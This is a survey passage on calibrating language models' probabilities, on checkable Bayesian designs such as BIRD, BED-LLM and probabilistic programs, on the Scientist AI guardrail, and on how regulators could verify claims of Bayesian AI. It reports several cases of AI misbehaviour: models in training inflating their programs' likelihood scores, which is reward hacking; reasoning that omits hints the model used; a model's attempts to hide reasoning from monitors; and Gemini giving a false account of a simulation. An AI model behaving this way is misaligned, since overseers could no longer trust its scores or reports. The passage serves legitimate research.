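Later work found that such a reward can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without teaching it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied Damani and colleagues' reward to Qwen3-8B. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not rise. When they moved from one mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

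Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that almost never outputs "30%" gets almost no chance to learn when "30%" would be right. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC did rise, from 0.54 to 0.69 on the reading questions. They started from a base model, which may have used a wider range of percentages than a finished reasoning model.

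To remedy this, Wang and colleagues show the model a full range of percentages before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one, which averages to the correct 40%. This extra stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed comparable.

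In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead separate the two goals, arguing that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This need not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible model, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues report that their method matches the accuracy of ordinary training and gives better calibration than the methods they compared it with.

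### Does the training teach a general skill?

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that calibration can be learned independently of factual knowledge. After training on mathematics alone, its model was much better calibrated on obscure factual questions and rivalled far stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

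A simpler explanation is that the training makes a model less confident about everything. Most models start out overconfident, so lower percentages would reduce the calibration error on almost any subject, especially on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, as this one did. But a uniform reduction can't improve the ranking of answers, so AUROC, which measures that ranking, is a better test. The paper reports competitive results on a ranking measure. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC on other datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after training on reading questions, but only from 0.53 to 0.60 after training on mathematics. Some ability to recognise errors seems to carry over, and how much depends on the training data.

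Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this on larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They used supervised training, with targets based on how often the model's repeated answers agreed and how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For GPT-4.1-mini, the calibration error on the three kinds of question used in training fell from between 0.41 and 0.75 to 0.08 or less. On new subjects the changes were much smaller:

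| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The ranking improved on all three subjects, but calibration got worse on the one where it was already good. Reporting only the average would hide this decline.

As a harder test, Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model used one general estimate of its own reliability, learning to state good percentages should also improve its comparisons. Neither model improved reliably, and training on comparisons didn't improve their percentages either. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini better results on new subjects than training on percentages alone, but it made Llama worse at comparisons than training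 on comparisons alone.

Bayesian teaching can also leave a gap between a model's stated beliefs and its choices. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only on the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about a user's preferences, recommendations calculated from Gemma's stated beliefs were 79% correct, but its direct recommendations were only 55% correct. Sun and colleagues' hail-warning models likewise learned to give better probabilities but did not make much better choices in separate conversations.

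Other attempts at transfer also worked best between similar tasks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence signals in a network's activations carried over between similar datasets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that transfer was most effective between tasks that require similar reasoning, although training on seven datasets together gave the best calibration on an unseen eighth. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that gains from training on mathematics extended to science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained.

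These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that trained models track their own consistency on any subject but track their accuracy mainly on familiar ones. If this finding explains the results, training on more subjects should help more than training longer on one.

A correction can also become outdated when the model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate confidence and applied it to versions of the main model from other stages of training. The confidence estimator worked well on those versions, but less consistently on later versions of a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward.

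It is uncertain how far these results apply to the leading models. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Damani and colleagues used one with 7 billion, and Tan and colleagues' largest had about 4 billion. A small model gets many questions wrong, so it has plenty of its own errors to learn from, but a much stronger model would need harder questions to make as many. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models, or models already trained to reason in words.

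## Can the inference be laid out so that people can check it?

Training can improve a model's probabilities, but the calculation stays inside the network, where nobody can check it directly. Developers can instead have a language model supply the inputs to a Bayesian calculation that ordinary software carries out and anyone can rerun. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model's inputs may still be wrong.

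The table compares three designs of this kind with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An orchestrator is a program that decides which models and tools to call.

| Design | What a reviewer can recompute | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplies priors and likelihoods | The posterior | The figures, and the assumption that symptoms are independent |
| Model writes a probabilistic program | The posterior, and often the program's fit to data | The program's account of how the evidence arises |
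| Orchestrator keeps running probabilities | Each update and each decision | The weight given to each model's message |
| Model reasons in writing | The arithmetic in the text | Whether the text produced the answer |

### A diagnosis from a table of numbers

Suppose a patient with a cough has a fever, feels breathless and is breathing fast. A program asks a model for the prior probability of three possible causes and for the probability of each symptom given each cause. The model supplies these invented figures:

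| | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Fever | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Breathlessness | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Fast breathing | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Product of the four | 0.0016 | 0.0300 | 0.0064 |
| Posterior | 4% | 79% | 17% |

The program multiplies the four figures in each column and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.038. A doctor can repeat this by hand, compare the priors with the clinic's records, or change one figure to see how much the result depends on it. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the probability of a clot is above 10% would order one for this patient.

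Suppose the model had set the chance of fever with a clot at 2% instead of 20%. The program would run as before, but it would give a 2% probability of a clot, and the doctor would not order the scan.

Even with correct figures, the answer can also be wrong if the symptoms depend on each other, as fever, chills and sweating did in the earlier example. If breathless patients always breathe fast and other patients never do, the program should count the pair only once. The probability of a clot is then 9.5%, just below the threshold for a scan. To catch this error, a reviewer needs to know how often the two symptoms occur together in each disease, which the table doesn't show. The table also leaves out heart failure, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

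### Rough judgments instead of precise percentages

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the model only for rough judgments. One example is whether to build a charging station at a given location. The model lists general factors, such as accessibility, before it sees any details of the location. It then rates up to 128 random combinations of these factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program converts the ratings to percentages and fits a probability to each value of each factor. For an actual location, the model only decides which values the description implies, and the program combines their probabilities.

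If two values each give a probability of 75%, the program multiplies their odds, 3 × 3 = 9, and returns 90%. This assumes that the factors are independent and that the prior is 50%. For a disease with a prior of 10%, evidence of the same strength would give a probability of only 50%.

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of descriptions that supported the same outcome. Human judges had decided which description in each pair supported it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. BIRD achieved an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for random guessing. Both systems assigned a probability to each description separately. When GPT-4 was given both descriptions together and only had to choose, it scored 0.54, so it could often identify a difference that its separate probabilities didn't reflect.

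Most of BIRD's advantage came from breaking the question into factors. A version that skipped the fitting and gave every value a probability of 75%, 50% or 25% scored 0.57 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.59 for the full method. The finer probabilities also barely improved accuracy on simple choices between two outcomes. With Llama 3.1, BIRD was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three sets of questions. With Llama 2, it was more accurate on one set and less accurate on two. These comparisons leave out cases that the model could not match to any factor.

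### Choosing the next question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used the same division of labour to decide what to ask next in 20 Questions. In each round, the model proposes a varied list of candidates, and the program removes any that clash with the earlier answers. The model then proposes up to 15 questions and gives the probability of each answer for each remaining candidate. From these the program calculates each question's expected information gain:

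gain = entropy of the answer averaged over the candidates − average entropy of the answer for a known candidate

Suppose four animals remain and two of them live in water. The question "Does it live in water?" has a gain of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the model gives "Is it beautiful?" a 50% chance of "yes" for every animal, that question has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Its answer is just as hard to predict, but it would not narrow the list.

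The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B on 100 animals, with the time each method took for the whole set.

| Method | Animals identified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 26 min |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 51% | 35 min |
| Model picks from the proposed questions | 61% | 45 min |
| Program picks the most even split | 87% | 2 h 31 min |
| BED-LLM | 95% | 2 h 29 min |
| BED-LLM without removing candidates | 46% | 3 h 11 min |

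Across 18 combinations of model and subject, BED-LLM's success rate at identifying the target was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of plain prompting. It took more than five times as long when the targets were animals. Almost all of the gain disappeared without the filter, because the models kept proposing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. For example, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks in one game after learning that the person was male.

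A reviewer can inspect the list of candidates and recalculate the gain of every question, but the system doesn't carry out a full Bayesian update. It drops any candidate for which the model gave an observed answer a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely. If the answer had a probability of 0.25 under one candidate and 0.95 under another, the two therefore count equally, although Bayes' rule would favour the second by almost 4 to 1. Choudhury and colleagues chose this shortcut because a full update would need too many calls to the model.

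### Problems written as programs

A probabilistic program describes how the evidence could have come about, including the random steps. The mammogram problem takes four lines:

```
cancer = flip(0.01)
positive = flip(0.90 if cancer else 0.09)
observe(positive is true)
return probability of cancer
```

A general-purpose engine runs the program and returns 9.2%. Unlike the table of symptoms, the program can also describe how one symptom depends on another. For example, it could first draw whether the patient is breathless and then make the chance of fast breathing depend on the result.

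*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models translate ordinary sentences into such programs, and illustrated the idea with small examples, such as working out who would win a tug-of-war. The system in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) writes a new program for every problem. Its language model translates the observations and questions, adds relevant background knowledge, lists which quantities depend on which, and then writes the program. In stories about sporting events, the system's answers matched people's judgments better than the language model's own answers did, with or without step-by-step reasoning. But people's judgments can be wrong, as in the mammogram example.

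Researchers have since extended the approach. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) treats ordinary Python code written by a model as a probabilistic program, so the model doesn't need a special language. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the posteriors from such programs to train models. That may improve a model's answers, but a reviewer again has no program to rerun unless the trained model also outputs one.

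A program can run without errors and still describe the world badly. Suppose a hospital admits four patients a day on average but occasionally admits 20. A model might describe the admissions with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. With an average of four, this distribution gives 20 or more admissions a probability of about one in 100 million per day. The code would look correct, and people would find the problem only by comparing the distribution with the data.

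Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, found errors of this general kind in 15% to 47% of the working programs that language models wrote from scratch. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right form, caught none of them. Xu and colleagues' own checks included simulating data from each fitted program and comparing it with the real data. On a set of 200 faulty programs, these checks caught 62% of the faults without a correct program for comparison, and 78% when software also tried some standard models. They wrongly flagged 2% of the correct programs.

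The results of the statistical checks also helped models repair their programs. Of the faults that the code alone doesn't reveal, GPT-5.1 fixed 92% when it received these results and 33% when it was told only that something might be wrong. Telling a model that its program had passed the ordinary tests could make repairs less successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 25% of the faults when told this and 75% when it had no test results. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen attempts, but the advantage of the statistical checks also held in pooled comparisons.

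All of these checks except simulation-based calibration need real data. A hospital has thousands of daily counts, but a program written for one unusual patient may have only that patient's symptoms to be compared with. Simulation-based calibration tests whether the engine recovers values that the program itself generated. Because it uses no real data, it can't on its own detect a program that fits the real data badly, as Xu and colleagues found.

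### Programs that inflate their own score

Developers might train a model to write better programs by rewarding it for the probability its programs assign to the data. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model and sets of three yes/no outcomes in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026). In both training runs, the model began to inflate its programs' scores within the first few steps.

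For example, a program that models three coin flips with a uniform prior over the chance of heads should give heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/12, and its probabilities for all eight possible sequences should sum to 1. If the program adds a bonus that multiplies every score by 100, the same sequence scores 8.3, which is too large to be a probability, and the program's predictions are no better.

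Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as this failure to sum to 1. They designed a restricted programming language and proved that no program written in it can do this. They also built a checker for PyMC, a widely used language, which rejected all 20 examples of likelihood hacking they had collected. These restrictions ensure that the score is a real probability, but a poor model can still pass, as the Poisson program for hospital admissions would.

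### One set of probabilities for several models

Many AI systems combine several models and tools, and their probabilities may be inconsistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example in which different components estimated the chances of four possible fields for the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics. Their estimates were 0.43, 0.44, 0.30 and 0.47, which sum to 1.64.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the orchestrator should keep a single set of probabilities about whatever matters for the task, such as whether a piece of code works. It treats every message from a model as evidence:

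new probability ∝ old probability × (likelihood of the message)^α

The exponent α sets how much weight a source gets. The orchestrator can learn α and the likelihoods from past tasks with known outcomes. The language models themselves don't have to be Bayesian.

Suppose the code has a 50% chance of working, and two reviewing models both approve it. Each is four times as likely to approve working code as broken code. If their errors are independent, the odds that the code works are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always agree, the second approval adds no information, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Setting α to 0.5 for each reviewer also gives odds of 4 to 1, since 2 × 2 = 4, but it would be too cautious for independent reviewers.

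The difference can change what the orchestrator does next. Suppose the loss is 10 for releasing broken code, 2 for holding back working code, and 1 for running a conclusive test. If the code has an 80% chance of working, the best choice without the test is to hold it back, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. That is more than the test's loss of 1, so the test is worth running. At 94%, releasing the code has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the orchestrator would skip the test. A reviewer with a log of the probabilities and losses can see why it skipped the test and ask whether the two approvals were independent.

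Papamarkou and colleagues are arguing for a design, and they describe their examples as starting points, not complete algorithms. They acknowledge limited evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks explicit probabilities. They expect their design to do better in long, high-stakes tasks, where uncertainty builds up and sources share errors. That is plausible but needs testing against a reasoning model that manages the same tools without the proposed layer.

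### Do reasoning models still need the structure?

The gains reported for BIRD and BED-LLM come from tests on older models without a reasoning mode. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models played 20 Questions about as well without BED-LLM's restrictions as with them, and concluded that such structures "may no longer be necessary". Their results are good evidence that a model no longer needs an outside program to update correctly on problems it can work through in one conversation.

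A structure can still help people check the answer. Filbry and colleagues themselves recommend that future systems keep an explicit record of their probabilities, so that these stay consistent across conversations and people can inspect them. The designs have also started to converge. When Gemini wrote and ran its own simulation in their tests, it was in effect using a probabilistic program, and a reviewer could rerun that code.

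### Can written reasoning replace a calculation?

A reasoning model can write out the priors, likelihoods and arithmetic by itself, and a reviewer can check each line. But the derivation may not have produced the answer, even if it is correct. The model could have reached an answer first and then chosen likelihoods that lead to it.

Research on other tasks shows that models' explanations do not always match how they reached their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked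 out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when it couldn't have found the answer without them. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning on tasks hard enough to require it. Bayesian updates often seem to require written reasoning. Gemma's posterior for the invented proteins was far off without reasoning and almost exact with it, so the model probably relied on the written arithmetic. But the arithmetic doesn't show where a model's likelihoods came from when the prompt didn't supply them. A model that favours a diagnosis could bias those figures and still do the arithmetic perfectly.

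One test is to change a figure in the written derivation and let the model continue. Changing the chance of fever with a clot from 20% to 2%, for example, should lower the probability of a clot from 17% to 2%. If the model still answers 17%, the derivation did not determine the answer. Probes, such as those in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, are another way to check the inference.

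When an outside program does the calculation, we know how it gets from the figures to the answer, so only the figures are in doubt. BIRD reduces the risk of biased figures by fixing the factors and their probabilities before the model sees the case, but the model can still misjudge which factors apply. A reviewer also needs the program's own log, because a model can give a false account of a calculation, as Gemini did when it made up a simulation.

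### Scientist AI and the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to make Bayesian prediction a basis for AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. The system could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

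Averaging over theories can limit how badly such a guardrail underestimates a danger. Let w be the posterior probability of the true theory and h the probability of harm according to that theory. The other theories can't contribute less than zero to the average, so

average probability of harm ≥ w × h, and therefore h ≤ average / w

If the true theory has a posterior of 20% and the average probability of harm is 1%, the true probability is at most 5%.

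We can't know w without knowing which theory is true. But if the true theory is on the list and the posterior is exact, then with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times the theory's prior, however much data arrives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues used similar reasoning in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their main results take the bound from a cautious theory that predicts a high probability of harm and is still plausible given the data.

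The choice of prior largely determines whether such a guarantee is useful. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%. Then w is only guaranteed to stay above 1 in 100,000. To ensure that the true probability of harm is at most 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would have to block every action with an average probability of harm above 1 in 100 million. The guarantee fails if the list of theories omits the true one. A broader list is more likely to include it, but usually leaves less prior probability for each theory. A broader list can also make a guardrail that relies on the most cautious plausible theory too restrictive, because one of the theories may predict harm from almost any action.

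The exact calculation is also infeasible, because no computer can list every theory of the world and work out each one's exact posterior. A real system would need a neural network to approximate the result. The guarantee then holds only if the approximation error is bounded, and the network's error can be largest in the rare situations where the guardrail matters most.

Karwowski and colleagues identify a more specific risk, likelihood hacking, and ask what language a system such as Scientist AI should use to write its theories. Suppose two theories start out equally likely and fit the data equally well. The first gives an action a 10% chance of causing harm and the second gives it none, so the average is 5%. If the second theory's likelihood is inflated by a factor of 100, the average falls to about 0.1%, and the guardrail may let the action through. A restricted language would prevent this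 inflation, but a properly written theory could still leave out the way the action does harm.

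## What would a regulator need to verify about a claim of Bayesian reasoning?

A developer who says a model "reasons in a Bayesian way" may mean that its probabilities are calibrated, that they are coherent, that it updates them correctly, or that the network itself carries out a Bayesian computation. A regulator can check the first three by questioning the model, but needs access to its weights to check the fourth. Current EU and US rules cover such claims mainly through requirements on accuracy and honest advertising, and the EU's articles on accuracy don't mention calibration.

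### Four claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads an emergency patient's notes and gives the probability of a blood clot in the lung. The company advertises it as "calibrated Bayesian AI". The evidence a regulator needs depends on what the company means by that phrase.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Access needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
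| Calibrated outputs | Clots occur about as often as the tool predicts, in patients like those it will assess | Queries, plus the patients' final diagnoses | A gap between forecasts and frequencies too large to be chance |
| Coherent outputs | Answers to related questions fit together within a stated tolerance | Queries | Contradictions beyond that tolerance that repeated answers can't explain |
| Correct updating | Answers match the exact posterior where it is known | Queries | Updates of the wrong size, or answers that depend on the order of the evidence when it is irrelevant |
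| Internal Bayesian computation | Researchers find the probabilities in the activations, and altering them changes the output as Bayes' rule implies | Weights | Altering the internal probabilities leaves the output unchanged |

Testers also need token probabilities if the tool calculates its output from them, because the test has to calculate the output the same way. Access to the training data helps them check whether it contains the test cases. When Li and colleagues tested Jev, 19 of their 60 medical items came from a public test suite on which Jev might have been evaluated or tuned, so they reported those items separately.

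Coherence is the cheapest claim to test because the test doesn't require diagnoses. Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight US cents. But the developer has to state how much deviation from the probability axioms is acceptable, since a system whose answers vary at random can't satisfy them exactly. TypeSafe's claim is about calibration, and the company doesn't promise that Jev's answers to separate questions will agree, so Jev's incoherence alone doesn't refute the claim.

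Testers can't check whether a tool updates correctly until they know the prior and the likelihoods. Suppose the clot tool puts the probability of a clot at 40% after a blood test whose result multiplies the odds by 10. That is correct only if the probability was 6.25% before the test, so testers need the tool's answers from both before and after. Success on problems that supply the likelihoods is limited evidence of how the tool performs on real notes, where it has to supply them itself.

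Queries alone cannot establish that a model uses Bayesian reasoning internally, because a table of stored answers could produce the same output. Researchers have to examine and alter the model's activations, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did for their four requirements. If the model only supplies numbers and an ordinary program does the calculation, a regulator needs the program and a log of its inputs instead of the model's weights.

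### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. According to *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe any known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, to report how the system performs for particular groups of people.

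Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions calibration. If a credit tool is right about 83% of applicants but states 98% confidence every time, its provider could declare an accuracy of 83% and omit the overconfidence. A regulator could still object under Article 13, which requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. A bank can't interpret "98%" without knowing how often such answers are right. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and "any other relevant performance metrics", so future standards could cover calibration.

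These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the Commission may limit the requirements where other EU law gives equal protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

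The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. The postponement doesn't name this article, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But Article 72 can have little practical effect before December 2027, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, and the article defining high-risk systems is also postponed. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use them to ask providers to track calibration.

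The Act's access rules would make some claims easier for authorities to test than others. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, through a programming interface where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether an authority could use it to test a claim about internal computation. The EU's AI Office has a broader power to order access to AI systems and explanations of them when one company developed both the model and the system, but this power doesn't cover medical devices and other regulated products.

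### What the FDA expects of Bayesian trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has directly addressed Bayesian claims for drug trials, but not for language models. A summary of its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026), covers the criteria for a trial's success, the use of data from earlier trials, and operating characteristics, meaning how often a trial design would reach right and wrong conclusions. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) emphasizes what the FDA requires of drug companies more than the permission to use Bayesian methods. Companies must justify their priors, evaluate the design in advance, often by simulation, and make the computation transparent enough for review.

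Even if the arithmetic is correct, a regulator needs to check how often a trial design would give a false success. In an invented trial, ten patients take a drug, and the company declares success if the posterior probability that more than half of all patients would respond is above 95%. With a uniform prior, success requires at least eight responses. If the true response rate is exactly 50%, eight or more patients respond in 5.5% of trials, and each of these is a false success.

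If the company adds to the prior an earlier study in which six of eight patients responded, seven responses are enough, and the rate of false success rises to 17.2%. Both analyses apply Bayes' rule correctly. The added prior may be reasonable if the earlier patients were similar, but a reviewer has to know about it and its effect. A regulator could likewise ask the maker of the clot tool what priors the tool uses, where they came from, and how often it would send patients home by mistake if those priors were wrong.

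The FDA also published two draft guidances on AI in January 2025. The draft on AI-enabled medical devices recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for relevant subgroups. It also discusses monitoring after release. The other draft covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It sets out seven steps for judging a model's credibility, starting with defining the question the model should answer and its context of use. The evidence required depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The clot tool would therefore need more evidence if its output alone determined who gets a scan than if a doctor used it as a second opinion.

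A model can be credible in this sense for one decision and not for another, so testing credibility is closer to testing a whole use of the model than to testing its calibration. The recommendations in both documents are non-binding, so neither requires a developer to show that its model's probabilities are calibrated.

### Banks' models

US bank regulators have long asked banks to validate models that produce estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. They replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes two parts of validation. A review of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, and outcomes analysis compares its output with what happened. Outcomes analysis is a natural place to check the calibration of default probabilities.

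The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, so examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general risk management expectations for banks still apply to generative AI.

A typed-decision model such as Jev is hard to classify. It writes no text, and it turns data into quantitative estimates, as the guidance's definition of a model requires. But it probably relies on a pretrained language model, so a bank could argue either way. If the guidance applies, a bank would still need to validate a model bought from another company. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that the same principles cover vendors' models, including the need to understand their design and development data. TypeSafe's secrecy about Jev's training would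 make that difficult.

Examiners have also received material specifically about AI. A framework from the OCC (2026) covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including for credit decisions, and has sections on model risk, testing and performance monitoring. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions examiners may ask and documents they may request.

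### The Workado case

Consumer-protection law covers advertising for ordinary products, so it reaches claims that these sector rules miss. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado had claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the company lacked competent and reliable evidence for this figure.

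The complaint also alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. In testing, it was about 53% accurate on non-academic text, hardly better than chance. Even if the 98% figure was true of academic writing, it could still have misled most of Workado's customers.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance.

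The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertises "calibrated probabilities". Evidence from its own test data would not support the claim for customers whose cases differ from that data, which is also the main issue in the dispute over Jev's calibration. "Bayesian AI" is harder to regulate, because customers may not read it as a claim that a test could disprove. A regulator could start by asking the company which of the four claims it intends to make.

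The FTC's case against Workado doesn't establish what test would be sufficient. It ended in a settlement that binds only Workado, and it concerned accuracy rather than probabilities. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing, but will likely require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

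### The precedent of DNA software

Courts and scientists have already argued about how to validate one Bayesian tool, probabilistic genotyping software, which interprets samples that contain DNA from several people. The software outputs a likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample with the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. It leaves the prior to the court. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect contributed at 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of only about 9%.

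Laboratories test the software on mixtures they make from known people's DNA. A 2018 study pooled results from 31 laboratories that had tested one widely used program, STRmix, on 2,825 mixtures from three to six people. The program was worse at distinguishing contributors from non-contributors when a contributor had supplied little DNA or when the mixture came from more people.

The definition of a likelihood ratio also provides a check. Among people who did not contribute, its average should be 1, because weighting each possible ratio by its probability gives

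Σ P(data | non-contributor) × P(data | contributor) / P(data | non-contributor) = Σ P(data | contributor) = 1

At most one non-contributor in 1,000 should therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory can simulate the profiles of many unrelated people and count how many get a ratio that high. Regulators could run the same check on any AI tool that reports the strength of evidence.

One dispute was about how far the tests extend. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president considered the software's reliability established for mixtures of up to three people, if the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. In a federal case in Michigan, STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million for a man estimated to have contributed 7% of a three-person mixture. The trial judge excluded the result in 2019, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. In a New York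 murder case in 2016, a judge excluded a STRmix result because the crime laboratory had not done its own validation of the program.

The presidential advisers also called for independent studies, because the programs' own developers had carried out most of the existing ones. In 2021 a draft review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable such methods were.

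Access to source code became a third issue. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2021 that a defendant's experts could examine the code of TrueAllele, a rival to STRmix. New York City's laboratory had used its own program, and a defence expert who gained access to its code found that the program could drop data from the calculation without users necessarily noticing.

The two leading DNA analysis programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, can also give very different results for the same DNA. William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described one such federal case in 2023. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. Both programs use Bayesian methods, so the difference must come from their models of the data and the settings that analysts chose. Knowing that a tool is Bayesian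 therefore gives a regulator little evidence that its numbers are right.

### A test protocol

A regulator could test the clot tool in eight steps, with the pass marks fixed before anyone sees the results:

1. **Fix the system.** The developer names the model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning mode and readout. The result applies only to that combination. Every response in Li and colleagues' test carried the same version label, which is good evidence that Jev did not change partway through.
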